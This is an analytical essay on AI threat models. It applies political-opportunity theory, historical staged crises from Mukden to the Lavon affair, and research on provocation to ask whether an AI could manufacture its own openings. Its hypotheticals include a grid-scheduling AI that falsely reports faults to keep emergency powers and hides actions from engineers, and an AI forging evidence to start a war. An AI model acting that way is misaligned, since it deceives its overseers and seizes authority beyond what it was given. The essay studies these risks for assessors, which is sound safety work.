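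#### Lasting conditions and external ones

Goodwin and Jasper suggest sorting political conditions by how long they last and by whether a movement can affect them. Some of their examples are below.

| | The movement can rarely affect it, or only slightly | The movement can affect it more often, or more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term | Constitutions, electoral systems, the state's physical capacity for repression | Laws, court decisions, administrative procedures |
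| Shorter-term | Accidents, scandals, shifts in elite alliances | Opponents' actions, media coverage, actual repression |

How long a condition lasts does not show whether it is external to a movement. A court decision may last for decades even though the movement brought the case, and an accident unrelated to the movement may be over in a day.

The state's capacity for repression belongs in a different category from its use of repression. Goodwin and Jasper note that the American government has far more capacity for repression than it had a century ago, but is less likely to send troops to massacre strikers. Protesters can do little about how many soldiers a government has, but they may have much more influence over whether it sends them, which is the decision a provocation is meant to affect.

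The boundaries in the table are not sharp, because an agent can prolong an opening it did not start. The antinuclear movement didn't cause the Chernobyl accident, but Goodwin and Jasper say it ensured that people remembered the accident. If a storm gave the scheduler three days of emergency authority, the scheduler might create a fourth itself by reporting that a repaired line was still unsafe.

#### The replies

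Tarrow (1999), in *Paradigm Warriors*, accused Goodwin and Jasper of attacking a caricature. He complained that they had quoted a snippet of his book, although eight pages earlier he had said that movements also depend on familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared beliefs. He added that researchers in his tradition had long studied how challengers, their opponents and third parties affect one another.

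But Tarrow accepted that people could misuse the concept. He illustrated this with a deliberately crude account of the 1994 rebellion in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. It treats the divided ruling party, the opposition's gains and the government's reluctance to use force as the opportunity the rebels had been waiting for. One of his objections to the parody is that, once a rebellion has happened, almost any earlier political change can look like an opportunity.

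McAdam conceded more, agreeing that researchers had paid too little attention to threats, which can also lead people to protest, and had written as if political changes compelled people to protest. People first have to interpret a change as an opportunity or a threat, and governments are interpreting it at the same time. He therefore proposed a model in which the two sides keep responding to each other. But the model still starts with what he calls "exogenous change processes", such as wars, mass migration and the decline of the cotton economy.

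Meyer accepts that the theory risks becoming a tautology, especially when researchers identify opportunities by first finding protests. He also reports that it has done poorly in many tests. In one, Goodwin had a team of scholars review a hundred books about movements, and they found at least one of McAdam's four conditions in only 59. Meyer doesn't consider this decisive, partly because the reviewers often disagreed and partly because some of the movements were artistic and made no political demands.

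One of Meyer's remedies is to look for "missed opportunities", when activists could have started a successful movement but didn't. If researchers can identify these, they are no longer defining opportunities by what followed. The same test would be useful for AI. An assessor should be able to say on which nights the scheduler could have got a bad approval past the engineers, including nights when it behaved well. An assessor who can find openings only by looking at incidents will conclude that every year without an incident had no openings.

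Another remedy is to ask what the opportunity is for. Meyer found that American activists against nuclear weapons mobilised people most easily when government policy was most hostile to their aims, which was also when they had least chance of changing it. A crisis could likewise help an AI with one aim and hinder it with another. A grid emergency might persuade managers to give the scheduler more authority, but it might also fill the control room with engineers, which would make it harder for the scheduler to hide something.

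Both sides in this dispute accept that some opportunities are external and others are made. But Goodwin and Jasper say that researchers too often treat the results of people's choices as fixed features of the environment.

### How capabilities and affordances can be orthogonal

Sharkey and colleagues say that absolute capabilities and available affordances are "orthogonal". This is hard to reconcile with their concept of reachable capabilities, since a capable enough system might persuade researchers to give it more affordances. They also say that capabilities and affordances "may become positively correlated" in very capable systems. Thieves are more likely to want such a system, and the system is more likely to be able to copy itself out of its developer's control. Either could give it affordances that nobody meant it to have.

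These statements are compatible because two factors can be independent in at least three senses. They are *distinct in definition* if either is conceivable without the other. They are *causally independent* if changing one would not change the other. They are *statistically independent* if knowing one does not help predict the other.

#### Distinct in definition

Capabilities and affordances have distinct definitions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a language model training on a fixed collection of text. Its absolute capabilities may grow enormously during training, but its affordances stay the same because all it can do is output predictions about the text. The two are orthogonal only in the fairly weak sense that they are different quantities, which could still be correlated, as height and weight are.

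#### Causally independent

A system's capabilities can affect its affordances. Two systems might be alike except that one is much more persuasive, and each might be able to communicate only with researchers through one terminal. They have the same affordances today, but by next week the more persuasive one may have convinced the researchers to give it internet access.

Write *C* for a system's absolute capabilities, *A*ₜ for its affordances at time *t*, and *E* for everything else that matters, such as how cautious the researchers are. Then

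*A*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*A*ₜ, *C*, *E*).

A developer can choose *C* and the initial affordances separately, so it makes sense to call them orthogonal. But reachable capabilities depend on later affordances, which *C* helps determine. Openings work the same way. The scheduler's skill today doesn't affect whether the grid is short of spare capacity today, but it may affect whether the grid is short next month.

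A system's affordances can also affect its capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues say that giving a system more affordances leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged. But they count the database a system consults as part of the system, and they note that the system could learn to attack computers from documents stored there. If a system used its internet access to add such documents to its database, its absolute capabilities would grow, even though being granted the access had not changed them.

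#### Statistically independent

Neither statistical nor causal independence implies the other. For example, if utilities in stormy regions bought the best schedulers, the most capable schedulers would be in the control rooms with the most emergencies, even if no scheduler had ever caused an emergency.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose that developers give internet access to ten in every hundred weak systems. They are more careful with strong systems and choose to connect only two in every hundred, but another eight persuade staff to connect them. A survey would find that ten per cent of each group had access. Capability and access would look unrelated, although most of the strong systems with access got it by being capable. If the developers became equally relaxed about both groups, strong systems would have access more often than weak ones.

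A lack of correlation between capability and affordances or opportunity is weak evidence that capable systems can't obtain affordances or create openings, unless we know what precautions people were taking. Multiplying the factors as if they were separate is valid only if they are statistically independent, and whether an AI can create its own openings is a causal question. Defining capability, affordances and opportunity differently doesn't settle whether they are independent or whether an AI can create openings.

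### Counting only what the agent cannot influence

One way to preserve the three-way split is to restrict "opportunity" to circumstances the agent cannot influence. Everything else counts as a capability or an affordance. For the scheduler, the storm is still an opportunity. Knowing how to leave the grid short of spare capacity is a capability, and the authority to approve outages is an affordance.

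This works well as a way to classify factors. In Clymer's story about U3, for instance, each factor would be counted once: the long rivalry between the United States and China as the opportunity, the skill to forge convincing evidence as a capability, and access to the intelligence agencies' networks as an affordance.

However, it makes capability much harder to measure. A laboratory can test whether a system writes convincing false reports, but it can't easily test whether the system could start a war, because that depends on how frightened officials would react and how hostile the two countries already are. In Kittle's terms, the system may have the ability to start a war between states that are already close to fighting, but not between friendly ones. The description of the ability then includes outside conditions, and a test under one set of conditions may provide little evidence about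 another.

The line between capability and opportunity would also differ between agents. A cyberattack on a bank is an outside event for a weak system, but a strong one might be able to carry it out. As systems improved, fewer events would count as opportunities. If an assessor found that a new system depended less on opportunity than the old one, the difference might be due only to the word's narrower coverage.

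Whether an opportunity is independent of the agent would also depend on the period considered. The scheduler can do little about how many lines are out for repair in the hour before a storm arrives, but it can do a great deal over a whole autumn. An assessor would have to choose a period before deciding what counted as an opportunity, and the system might be planning over a longer one.

The restriction wouldn't guarantee statistical independence either, since the best schedulers might still be in the stormiest regions. It would guarantee that the agent can't influence its opportunities, but only because of how "opportunity" is defined, which is the tautology that Goodwin and Jasper complained about. "This system cannot influence its opportunities" would be true of any system, whereas an assessor would need evidence for "This system cannot start a war", which might be false.

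## How have people created the crises they then used?

There is little direct evidence about whether an AI system could start a war or a panic, but there is much about people who have tried. Armies, governments and intelligence services have staged attacks and paid for riots so that they could do things they otherwise couldn't, and historians have spent decades working out what happened. Five well-known cases between 1931 and 1954 give some idea of how much such plans depend on ingenuity and how much on what the plotters already had. Two of the five are imperfect examples, because historians still argue about who started the Reichstag fire, and Germany had decided to invade Poland well before the SS staged an attack at Gleiwitz.

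### Mukden, 1931

Japan already had an army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Treaties gave Japan a leased territory on the coast and the South Manchurian Railway, and it ran the police, taxes and schools along the railway, including in large parts of the city of Mukden (now Shenyang). The Kwantung Army protected these interests, and some of its officers wanted to occupy the rest of Manchuria, but they lacked permission. The Japanese foreign minister, Shidehara, favoured friendship with China, and the Chinese authorities were trying to settle the latest dispute, over a Japanese captain whom Chinese soldiers had killed.

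On the night of 18 September 1931, an explosion damaged the railway just outside Mukden. The damage was so slight that the next train passed over the spot and arrived on time. Japanese officers blamed Chinese soldiers. About an hour and a half later, Japanese troops attacked a Chinese barracks and the walled city, and they held Mukden by morning.

*Japanese Aggression Against China* describes the Mukden incident in detail. It is part of the 1948 judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo. The judges found that Japanese officers had planned the incident as an excuse to occupy Manchuria and set up an obedient new state there. The army had secretly installed heavy guns in Mukden eight days earlier. A company commander in the nearby town of Fushun had also asked local people what they would do if something happened in Mukden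 on 18 September and he had to leave. The defence argued that he had simply guessed the date on which the Chinese would attack, but the judges didn't believe this.

A provocation normally works only if the other side reacts, but the Chinese wouldn't. Their commander, Marshal Chang Hsueh-liang, had confined his men to barracks so that they wouldn't clash with Japanese troops on night exercises nearby, and once the fighting began, China declared that it would not resist. The plotters therefore had to invent a Chinese attack, and the reaction they needed was from their own side.

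The army's commander, General Honjo, was far away in Port Arthur and first heard of the fighting from a news agency. According to evidence at the trial, his headquarters then received a telegram reporting that the Chinese were bringing up reinforcements, when they were in full retreat. His staff urged him to use all the force he had, and he agreed. Japanese troops went into action that night along about 400 miles of railway. Their officers could count on them to obey, because military regulations required soldiers to follow even an illegal order and held only the person who gave it responsible. In 1923, a court martial had acquitted military policemen who killed a child because a superior told them to.

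The government in Tokyo didn't want a war, and on 19 September the cabinet resolved that the fighting should not spread. But the plotters only needed the cabinet not to stop them. The war minister, Minami, kept reporting that the latest advance was only protective and would go no further. The prime minister, Wakatsuki, recalled that Minami showed him lines on a map that the army would not cross, and that the army crossed them almost daily. On 21 September, 4,000 troops entered Manchuria from Korea, then a Japanese colony, without the required approval of the emperor. The next day the cabinet agreed to fund the deployment.

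Rumours of the plot reached Tokyo beforehand, Shidehara protested, and Minami sent General Tatekawa to stop it. Tatekawa reached Mukden on the afternoon of the 18th and let some officers take him to an inn, where he listened to the distant firing in the company of geisha and slept soundly until morning. The tribunal concluded that he had been the plot's leader in Japan.

Historians disagree about how far up the plot went. Some think officers in Manchuria acted on their own and against repeated orders. The tribunal also blamed officers of the General Staff in Tokyo, and some historians doubt that a small group could have defied its superiors without at least their tacit approval. Three participants later named a total of 26 officers who took part, knew in advance or helped set up the new state.

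The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton to investigate. *Manchurian Dispute*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of the commission's 1932 report, says the commission did not regard the Japanese operations as legitimate self-defence, though it accepted that officers on the spot might have thought they were defending themselves. By then the new state of Manchukuo already existed. Japan left the League the following year and kept Manchuria until 1945.

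#### Two plots that failed

Japanese officers had tried something similar twice before. Their failures are useful because the people, the place and the grievances were much the same.

In June 1928, officers of the Kwantung Army blew up the train of Chang Tso-lin, the warlord who then ruled Manchuria, and killed him. They hoped to make his son the figurehead of a new state under Japanese control. They then sought an order sending the whole Kwantung Army into action, but a staff officer blocked it, apparently because he didn't understand what the others intended. The son, Marshal Chang Hsueh-liang, was less obedient than they had hoped and joined the Chinese Nationalists within about six months.

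In March 1931, officers in Tokyo planned to overthrow the government. A crowd would demonstrate against parliament and clash with the police, and the conspirators would add to the alarm with practice bombs until the disorder seemed to justify martial law. They visited the war minister, Ugaki, and left thinking he would cooperate. Then Okawa, a civilian conspirator, wrote Ugaki an enthusiastic letter about the great mission about to descend on him. Ugaki finally understood the plan and told them to stop.

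The 1928 bombing was more destructive than the one in September 1931, which barely damaged the track. But the September plot succeeded because the people who had to act next were either part of it or willing to go along. Colonel Itagaki, one of its leaders, was in Mukden that night to approve the first attacks. When a Japanese consular official suggested negotiating, one of Itagaki's companions drew his sword. One well-placed person outside the plot had been enough to end each of the earlier attempts, in 1928 and March 1931.

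The 1928 attempt may also have made the later one easier. Prime Minister Tanaka wanted to court-martial the killers, but the army refused, and the quarrel helped bring down his government. The officers of 1931 had good reason to expect that nobody would punish them.

### The Reichstag fire, 1933

Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks when the German parliament building, the Reichstag, burned on 27 February 1933. He did not yet have dictatorial powers, most of his cabinet weren't Nazis, and an election was six days away. But his government had enrolled thousands of his stormtroopers as auxiliary police, and Germany's president could suspend civil liberties by decree in an emergency.

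The Nazi leaders declared that the Reichstag fire was the start of a communist rising, and the stormtroopers began arresting communists that night. The next morning the cabinet drew up a decree that ended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and President Hindenburg signed it the same day. The historian Richard Evans, writing in the London Review of Books in 2014, calls the decree the first of two documents on which the dictatorship rested. The second was the Enabling Act of 23 March, which let Hitler and his ministers make laws by themselves. An intimidated parliament passed it. By the summer the Nazis had sent more than 100,000 opponents to concentration camps. They kept renewing the decree until 1945.

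Nobody seriously disputes any of this. The dispute is about who started the fire.

#### One man or several

Police found a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside the burning Reichstag with firelighters. He maintained until his execution that he had acted alone. The Nazis said communists had organised the fire. Communist exiles replied in 1933 with *The Brown Book*, which claimed that Nazi arsonists had come through a tunnel from the official residence of Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest colleagues, and left van der Lubbe to take the blame.

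Many people believed *The Brown Book* until Fritz Tobias, a West German official, argued in articles from 1959 and then in a long book that van der Lubbe had acted alone. Evans agrees. Investigators found no trace of flammable liquids or containers. Steam pipes made the tunnel almost impassable, and passers-by heard glass breaking just before they saw flames, which would be odd if the arsonists had used the tunnel. Several documents that seemed to prove a Nazi conspiracy turned out to be forgeries, including a set of interviews, supposedly from 1931, in which Hitler discussed burning down the Reichstag.

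In History News Network's *Are Historians Too Credulous of the Single Culprit Explanation*, the historian Benjamin Carter Hett replies that Evans relies on Tobias and that Tobias wasn't honest. The tests that found no flammable liquid were done on a carpet from another room, not the main chamber, where the fire did its serious damage. Tobias also had, but never published, a 1956 letter in which the chemist who did those tests recalled concluding that the fire was a carefully prepared arson using a liquid. According to Hett, the single-culprit story came from former Gestapo officers who faced criminal investigations after the war and wanted to look like honest detectives. Tobias wrote in a private memorandum that he had done his research with official approval, at first to defend one of those officers.

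In 2019, German newspapers published a sworn statement that Hans-Martin Lennings, a former stormtrooper, had made in 1955. According to DW's *New report casts doubt on Reichstag fire*, Lennings said that he and his comrades drove van der Lubbe from an infirmary to the Reichstag that night, and that there was already smoke in the building when they arrived. The Local's *Ex-Nazi testimony casts fresh doubt on 1933 Reichstag blaze* (2019) adds that he said they had protested against van der Lubbe's arrest because of the smoke they had seen. It is unclear why stormtroopers would have driven him there, and this is one man's account from 22 years after the fire.

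Hett's evidence does more to discredit Tobias than to show who else was in the building. The chemist's letter, for instance, reports an opinion he gave in 1933, and Evans points out that it would have been dangerous then for the experts at the trial not to find signs of a conspiracy. But forged evidence against the Nazis doesn't show that they were innocent. It seems best to leave the question open.

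#### The opening under either account

If the Nazis started the Reichstag fire, they created their own opportunity. If van der Lubbe acted alone, the fire was external to them, and he created an opportunity that only they, his enemies, could use. Some historians think he wanted to stir Germans to rise up against Hitler. In that case, he resembles the kidnapper in Kittle's tennis example, who can create an opportunity but not use it, except that van der Lubbe did not intend to create this one.

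Even on that account, the Nazis added the false claim of a communist revolution. They needed people to believe it because a fire in one building doesn't justify ending civil liberties across a country, but a revolution might seem to. The court in Leipzig assumed that communists were behind the fire but still acquitted the four men tried with van der Lubbe, for lack of evidence.

Whether this counts as a fabricated emergency depends partly on what the Nazis believed. Evans writes that a communist plot seemed obvious to Hitler, which would make the emergency a convenient mistake. Hett says that police officers tried to frame innocent people, and that one invented evidence. Both accounts could be true, since an investigator may fake evidence for something he or his superiors already believe.

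The historian Hans Mommsen, who supported Tobias, saw the Nazis as opportunists who seized on chance events. Opportunists don't need to be good at causing crises if they are ready for one and hold an office that lets them put a decree before the president the next day.

The non-Nazi ministers, who were a majority of the cabinet, probably could not have known who started the Reichstag fire, so they would presumably have agreed to the same decree whoever was responsible. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether people created a crisis or only used it, because the reaction looks the same in both cases.

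### Gleiwitz, 1939

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. To make the attack look real, they killed Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old Silesian who sold farm equipment, and left his body at the station. The attack was one of about two dozen incidents the SS staged along the border. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

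The invasion of Poland didn't depend on the staged incidents. In April 1939, Hitler told his forces to be ready to attack at any time from 1 September. On 22 August he told his generals that he would find a propaganda reason for starting the war, and that it didn't have to be plausible. He set the attack for 26 August and then postponed it by a few days, so the troops were already waiting at the border while the SS prepared its raid.

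Earlier in the summer, Germany had lacked confidence that the Soviet Union would stay out. It gained that confidence by negotiating the pact that the two countries signed on 23 August. If anything in those weeks gave Germany an opening, it was much more likely the pact than the raid.

German leaders wanted the staged attacks to convince their own public that the war was self-defence, and they hoped that Britain and France might hesitate to help Poland. Both countries declared war on Germany on 3 September. The effect on German opinion is harder to judge, because newspapers had already spent months accusing Poles of atrocities against the German minority. When Hitler announced the war, he spoke of Polish attacks on the border but didn't mention Gleiwitz by name.

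Alfred Naujocks, the SS officer who led the raid, described it in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials in 1945. Historians accept the main facts, though many of the details depend on his account.

#### Pretexts and openings

A *pretext* is a false or insincere reason for doing something, whereas an opening changes whether the actor can do it. The two can be told apart by asking whether the action would have succeeded without the staged event. Germany would have invaded Poland on the same morning, with the same divisions, even without the raid at Gleiwitz. The raid was therefore a manufactured crisis, because Germany staged it to gain from the reaction, but it wasn't a made opening for the invasion.

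The officers at Mukden had also decided what they wanted long before they staged anything. But a colonel couldn't order the occupation of Manchuria. He needed a commander who believed, or could claim to believe, that the Chinese had attacked, and a cabinet that would have to deal with a battle already in progress. Hitler could give the order himself. A pretext creates an opening only if the people who decided to act couldn't already carry out their decision.

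One event can be a pretext for one purpose and an attempt to create an opening for another. If the border incidents had kept Britain and France out of the war, Germany could have fought Poland alone, which it couldn't arrange by giving orders. The incidents failed to do this, and both countries declared war.

Gleiwitz is weak evidence that staging an attack is a good way to get a war, because the German government already had an army ready to invade. Similarly, an AI that already controlled a country's armed forces might stage an attack before using them, but that would be little evidence about whether a weaker system could get control of the forces by staging one.

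### Iran, August 1953

Iran already had real unrest before foreign intelligence services paid people to add to it. Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh had nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951, and Britain responded with a boycott that cut off most of Iran's oil income. By the summer of 1953, some of Mosaddegh's allies, including influential clerics, had turned against him, and he had just held a widely criticised referendum on dissolving parliament.

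The British and American governments wanted Mosaddegh gone but had no easy way to remove him. Their intelligence services, MI6 and the CIA, had money, friendly journalists and politicians, contacts in the army, and agents who could raise a crowd. They also persuaded the Shah, Iran's monarch, to sign a decree dismissing Mosaddegh. The decree would work only if soldiers obeyed it and enough people accepted the result.

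The first attempt failed on the night of 15 August, when troops loyal to Mosaddegh arrested the officer who brought him the decree. The Shah fled the country. Over the next few days, crowds in Tehran pulled down statues of the Shah and his father. Many of the demonstrators were real supporters of Tudeh, the communist party. Participants in the operation later said that their agents had paid others to pose as communists to frighten people who might otherwise have stayed neutral. Earlier that summer, Iranians working for the CIA had threatened religious leaders while pretending to be communists.

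Mosaddegh then sent the police to clear the streets, and Tudeh told its supporters to stay at home. On 19 August, a royalist crowd gathered and met less resistance than it would have a day earlier. Army units with tanks joined it. By evening, Fazlollah Zahedi, the general the Shah had chosen, was in charge. Between 200 and 300 people died in the fighting.

Historians disagree about how much of this was the work of MI6 and the CIA. Some think the coup would not have happened without their planning and money. Others think clerics, officers and ordinary royalists brought Mosaddegh down largely on their own initiative after the foreign plan had collapsed. They can point out that by 18 August CIA headquarters had concluded that the operation had failed and had told its people in Tehran to stop.

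The two sides largely agree that the foreign services made the coup more likely, and a made opening requires no more than that. But the message from headquarters is poor evidence that they controlled it. In Mele's terms, the foreign services may have shown a simple ability to bring about Mosaddegh's fall but not much intentional ability to do so. They tried several things, the main one failed, and the result they wanted came after headquarters had given up. An agent that needed a particular crisis on a particular day couldn't have relied on a plan like this.

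Iranians suspected foreign involvement from the start. *The New York Times* published the CIA's own secret history of the operation in 2000, and the agency acknowledged its role in 2013.

### The Lavon affair, 1954

In 1954, Britain was negotiating to withdraw its troops from their base beside the Suez Canal. Many Israeli officials thought the troops restrained Egypt and Israel would be less safe without them. Israel had no say in the decision, but its military intelligence service had a small network of agents in Egypt, most of them young Egyptian Jews.

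In July, the agents set off small bombs at a post office and at American libraries in Cairo and Alexandria. The plan was for Britain and the United States to blame Egyptian extremists, decide that the Egyptian government couldn't keep order, and leave the troops where they were. The bombs killed nobody and did little damage.

On 23 July, one of the devices went off early while an agent was carrying it. The police arrested him and soon found the other agents. Four days later, Britain and Egypt agreed the main terms of the withdrawal.

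Egypt put the agents on trial that December and hanged two of them. Israel's prime minister, Moshe Sharett, who hadn't known about the operation beforehand, publicly denounced the trial. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, said he had never given the order, but the head of military intelligence said Lavon had. Lavon resigned in 1955. Five years later, evidence emerged that officers had forged a document and lied to investigators, and a committee of ministers cleared Lavon. David Ben-Gurion, who was prime minister by then, rejected the committee's findings and resigned, and the quarrel split his party. Historians still disagree about who gave the order. Israel publicly honoured the surviving agents in 2005.

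Bad luck and amateurish agents contributed to the failure, but the plan would probably have failed even if nobody had been caught. It depended on the British government drawing one particular conclusion from a few small fires and then reversing a policy it had good reasons for. The base was expensive, and Egyptian hostility to it was among the reasons Britain wanted to leave, so more disorder could just as easily have persuaded ministers to go sooner. AI Impacts' objection to long chains of human reactions applies well here, although this chain had only two or three links.

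### Skill, standing power and existing tensions

The five cases compare as follows.

| Case | What was missing | What the actor already had | What the actor caused, staged or invented | Whose reaction was needed, and whether it came | When the truth emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | Permission to occupy Manchuria | Command of troops on the spot | An explosion and a Chinese attack | The army moved at once, and the cabinet gave way | Rumours beforehand, a court's finding in 1948 |
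| Reichstag, 1933 | Legal power to crush opponents | The chancellorship and auxiliary police | A communist rising; possibly the fire | The cabinet and president agreed within a day | Still in dispute |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | Little except an excuse | An army ready to invade | A Polish attack | Britain and France did not hold back | 1945 |
| Iran, 1953 | A way to remove the prime minister | Money, agents and the Shah's decree | Part of the unrest | Crowds and soldiers turned, after a failed first attempt | Mostly from 2000 |
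| Lavon affair, 1954 | A reason for Britain to stay in Egypt | A small network of agents | Attacks for others to take the blame | Britain left anyway | Within weeks in Egypt |

Famous plots are a biased sample, so the table can't show how often such plans succeed. It is more useful for comparing what the plotters already had when they started.

Skill seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The men who planned Mukden let the secret reach the foreign minister and told townspeople the date, and their bomb failed to stop a train, but they still took Manchuria. The Lavon plot was also clumsy, but the plotters had nothing to fall back on when it went wrong.

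The Mukden officers had standing power, meaning power they already held, such as troops, an office or the right to give orders. The group that staged the attack also commanded the units that responded to it, so it could supply much of the reaction itself. It could also act on the false story before anyone could check it. By the time the cabinet met on 19 September, the army had taken the city. The Nazis had a similar advantage in 1933, when stormtroopers were making arrests before the ministers had met. The Israeli agents, by contrast, could only create the event and hope that someone else would respond.

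An assessor who estimates capability, affordances and opportunity separately should therefore worry about the link between affordances and opportunity. In these cases the chance of an opening, P(*O* | *C*, *A*), seems to have depended at least as much on affordances (*A*) as on capability (*C*). A moderately capable scheduler that reports faults on the power grid and has the authority to respond to them is in something like Itagaki's position. It could report a fault that didn't exist and use emergency powers to deal with it, without persuading anyone. A much more capable scheduler that had to convince an independent engineer first would be closer to the position of the March 1931 plotters, who needed Ugaki's agreement.

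Skill still matters, partly because people often use it to gain standing power. Hitler needed considerable political ability to become chancellor. But an AI system may not need such ability if its owners give it the authority.

The plotters all exploited tensions that already existed. Japanese officers and Chinese nationalists resented each other, many middle-class Germans feared communists, and Iran was in turmoil. As in Lebow's distinction between a war's underlying causes and its trigger, the plotters mostly supplied a trigger and chose a date. A large part of each opportunity therefore came from conditions outside the plot. The same explosion on a railway between two friendly countries would have led only to repairs and perhaps an inquiry.

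Over a longer period, the plotters' friends had also helped create the public's hostility. For more than two years before Mukden, Okawa had toured Japan with help from the army's General Staff, giving lectures to build support for taking Manchuria. The tribunal thought that relations with China might have returned to normal without the military's agitation. Someone who looked only at September 1931 would have seen the public's anger as a fixed feature of the situation.

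These cases also bear on Kraus's objection that somebody in the story of Sable's pandemic would have suspected an AI. At Mukden, many people suspected the army, some of them before the explosion, but it made no difference because the army didn't need their trust. Sable's plan depends on trust, so suspicion would damage it much more.

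## How much control over crises have capable human actors had?

Five famous plots can't show how often such plans work. Political scientists have looked for patterns in thousands of disputes, attacks and emergencies. Their evidence suggests that powerful people can often make an existing conflict worse, but that much of what happens next depends on the people they are trying to provoke.

### Leaders who need a distraction

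The *diversionary theory of war* holds that leaders in trouble at home start disputes abroad. A foreign enemy can unite the public, take the blame for domestic problems or give the leader a chance to look competent. If power gives anyone control over crises, national leaders should have it, because they have armies, diplomats and often a friendly press.

Researchers have tested this theory for decades, with mixed results. Some found that American presidents used force more often when the economy was weak or their approval ratings were falling. Others, using different lists of incidents or different statistical methods, found no connection. There is even some evidence that leaders at high risk of losing office start fewer conflicts than secure ones.

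Their rivals may be part of the explanation. Suppose a president facing a difficult election would welcome a small confrontation at sea. The rival government can read the opinion polls too, so it may keep its ships in port until after the election. Political scientists call this *strategic conflict avoidance*, and some have found that states are less likely to pick fights with countries whose leaders are in domestic trouble. The leaders with the strongest motive for a confrontation would then have the fewest chances to start one, so a researcher who counted confrontations might find no sign of the motive.

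A weak correlation may therefore mean that crises are hard to create when everyone can see who would benefit, rather than that leaders don't want to create them. But rivals can guard against someone only if they know about that person's motive. In Clymer's story, neither China nor the United States could guard against U3, because neither knew that an AI wanted them to fight.

Wars are also rare, which makes the theory hard to test. In *Diversionary Escalation*, Ayers, Blair and colleagues instead studied a war already under way, between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas region. International monitors there used patrols, sensors and aerial surveillance to record about 1.87 million ceasefire violations between April 2015 and February 2022, when Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The researchers compared these records with detailed data on opposition protests in Russia. Separatist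 violence rose after periods of heightened protest, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work. Russian television, radio and newspapers also became more hostile to Ukraine when protests increased.

The timing alone doesn't prove that Moscow ordered the violence. Separatist commanders had their own reasons to fight, and the same events could have led to both protests in Russia and shooting in Ukraine. But the media changed at the same time, which makes a deliberate policy more likely because the government controlled much of the press.

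According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the researchers started from the premise that escalating an existing conflict is easier for a leader than starting a new one. Their results fit this premise but don't test it, because they didn't compare the Donbas with new wars. The premise is still plausible, because escalation needs no declaration of war and a government can deny responsibility for what its proxies do. Ukraine also couldn't avoid the confrontation by keeping its forces away, as the rival navy could, because the front line already ran through its territory.

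Russia was making an opening by worsening a crisis. This requires an existing conflict, although Russia had helped to create this one.

### How often governments take the bait

Terrorists usually have much less power than national leaders, so they depend more on how others react. *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks* (Carter, 2013) analysed more than 9,700 attacks by domestic groups in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004. Carter calls an attack on civilians "terrorist" and an attack on soldiers or police "guerrilla", so one group can carry out both. Governments responded with force to about 1 per cent of the terrorist attacks and almost 10 per cent of the guerrilla attacks.

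These figures don't measure how often provocation succeeds, because many attackers didn't want a forceful response, which can destroy a small group. Carter concludes that groups mostly used guerrilla attacks to provoke the government and terrorist attacks to avoid provoking it. The figures also cover only physical force that the police, army or secret services used in direct response to a particular attack, so they exclude responses such as a harsh new law or a war that began months later.

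Carter uses a simple model to work out when provocation makes sense. Write *c* for the damage an attack does, *k* for what it costs the group, and *π* for the total harm that a forceful response would do. A share *α* of that harm falls on the group's members, and the rest falls on civilians. The government benefits from harming the group and loses support when it harms civilians, so it responds if *α* is more than a half. If the government responds, the group gets

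*c* − *k* − *απ* + (1 − *α*)*π*.

This is better than doing nothing if *α* < ½ + (*c* − *k*)/2*π*. Provocation is therefore possible only if the government's targeting is accurate enough for it to respond, but not so accurate that the group would rather do nothing.

In Carter's model, whenever the government chooses to respond, more than half the harm falls on the group, so the group would have done better if the government had ignored the attack. The group attacks because the attack is worthwhile despite the response. It can gain from the response only if something makes the government respond when it shouldn't, such as poor intelligence or a public that demands action. Carter also analyses a version in which doing nothing harms the government.

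The data suggest that groups are good at predicting how governments will react. They were more likely to attack soldiers and police if the government's previous forceful response to such an attack had harmed many civilians. But this held only while they could expect to lose no more than about three of their own members to death, injury or prison. When expected losses were higher, guerrilla attacks became much rarer. A statistical model in which groups anticipated the government's response correctly predicted 84 per cent of their decisions, compared with 62 per cent for one in which they didn't.

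Even groups that could predict a government's reaction could not fully control it, because it depended partly on the government's ideology. A government of average ideology had about a 4 per cent chance of responding forcefully to an attack on the security forces. The chance was over three-quarters higher for a moderately more right-wing government. Governments were also less likely to use force if they didn't know which group was responsible, which may be one reason why plotters use false flags rather than anonymous attacks.

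The target's weakness matters too. In *When Do States Take the Bait?*, Blankenship (2018) used data from many countries between 1981 and 2011 to study why governments fall into the well-known trap of answering terrorism with repression. States with little bureaucratic capacity were the most likely to do so. Blankenship argues that they know too little about their own populations to find the terrorists, so they can't crack down selectively. Legal and political limits on a country's leaders had no clear effect.

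Even a harsh response may not give the provoker what they want. *The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models an extremist faction that competes with moderates for the support of the same population. A crackdown may help the extremists by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives, but it need not. If soldiers search a village brutally, the villagers may conclude that the government was always their enemy, but they may conclude the opposite if the police arrest only the bombers.

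It can also be hard to tell whether a provocation worked. *Coercion and Provocation*, which uses survey experiments, observes that threats and force often seem to make their targets more determined, when the expected costs should make them less so. It proposes that this happens because people care about their reputation and honour. It also considers the possibility that observers misjudged how determined the target already was, in which case the provoker may have changed very little.

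### How a third party can start a fight

A third party can also provoke a crisis between two sides. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström show how an extremist can push two leaders into a conflict that neither wants, without deceiving either of them. One of their examples is the 2001 attack on India's parliament by Pakistani-backed militants, after which both countries moved troops to their shared border.

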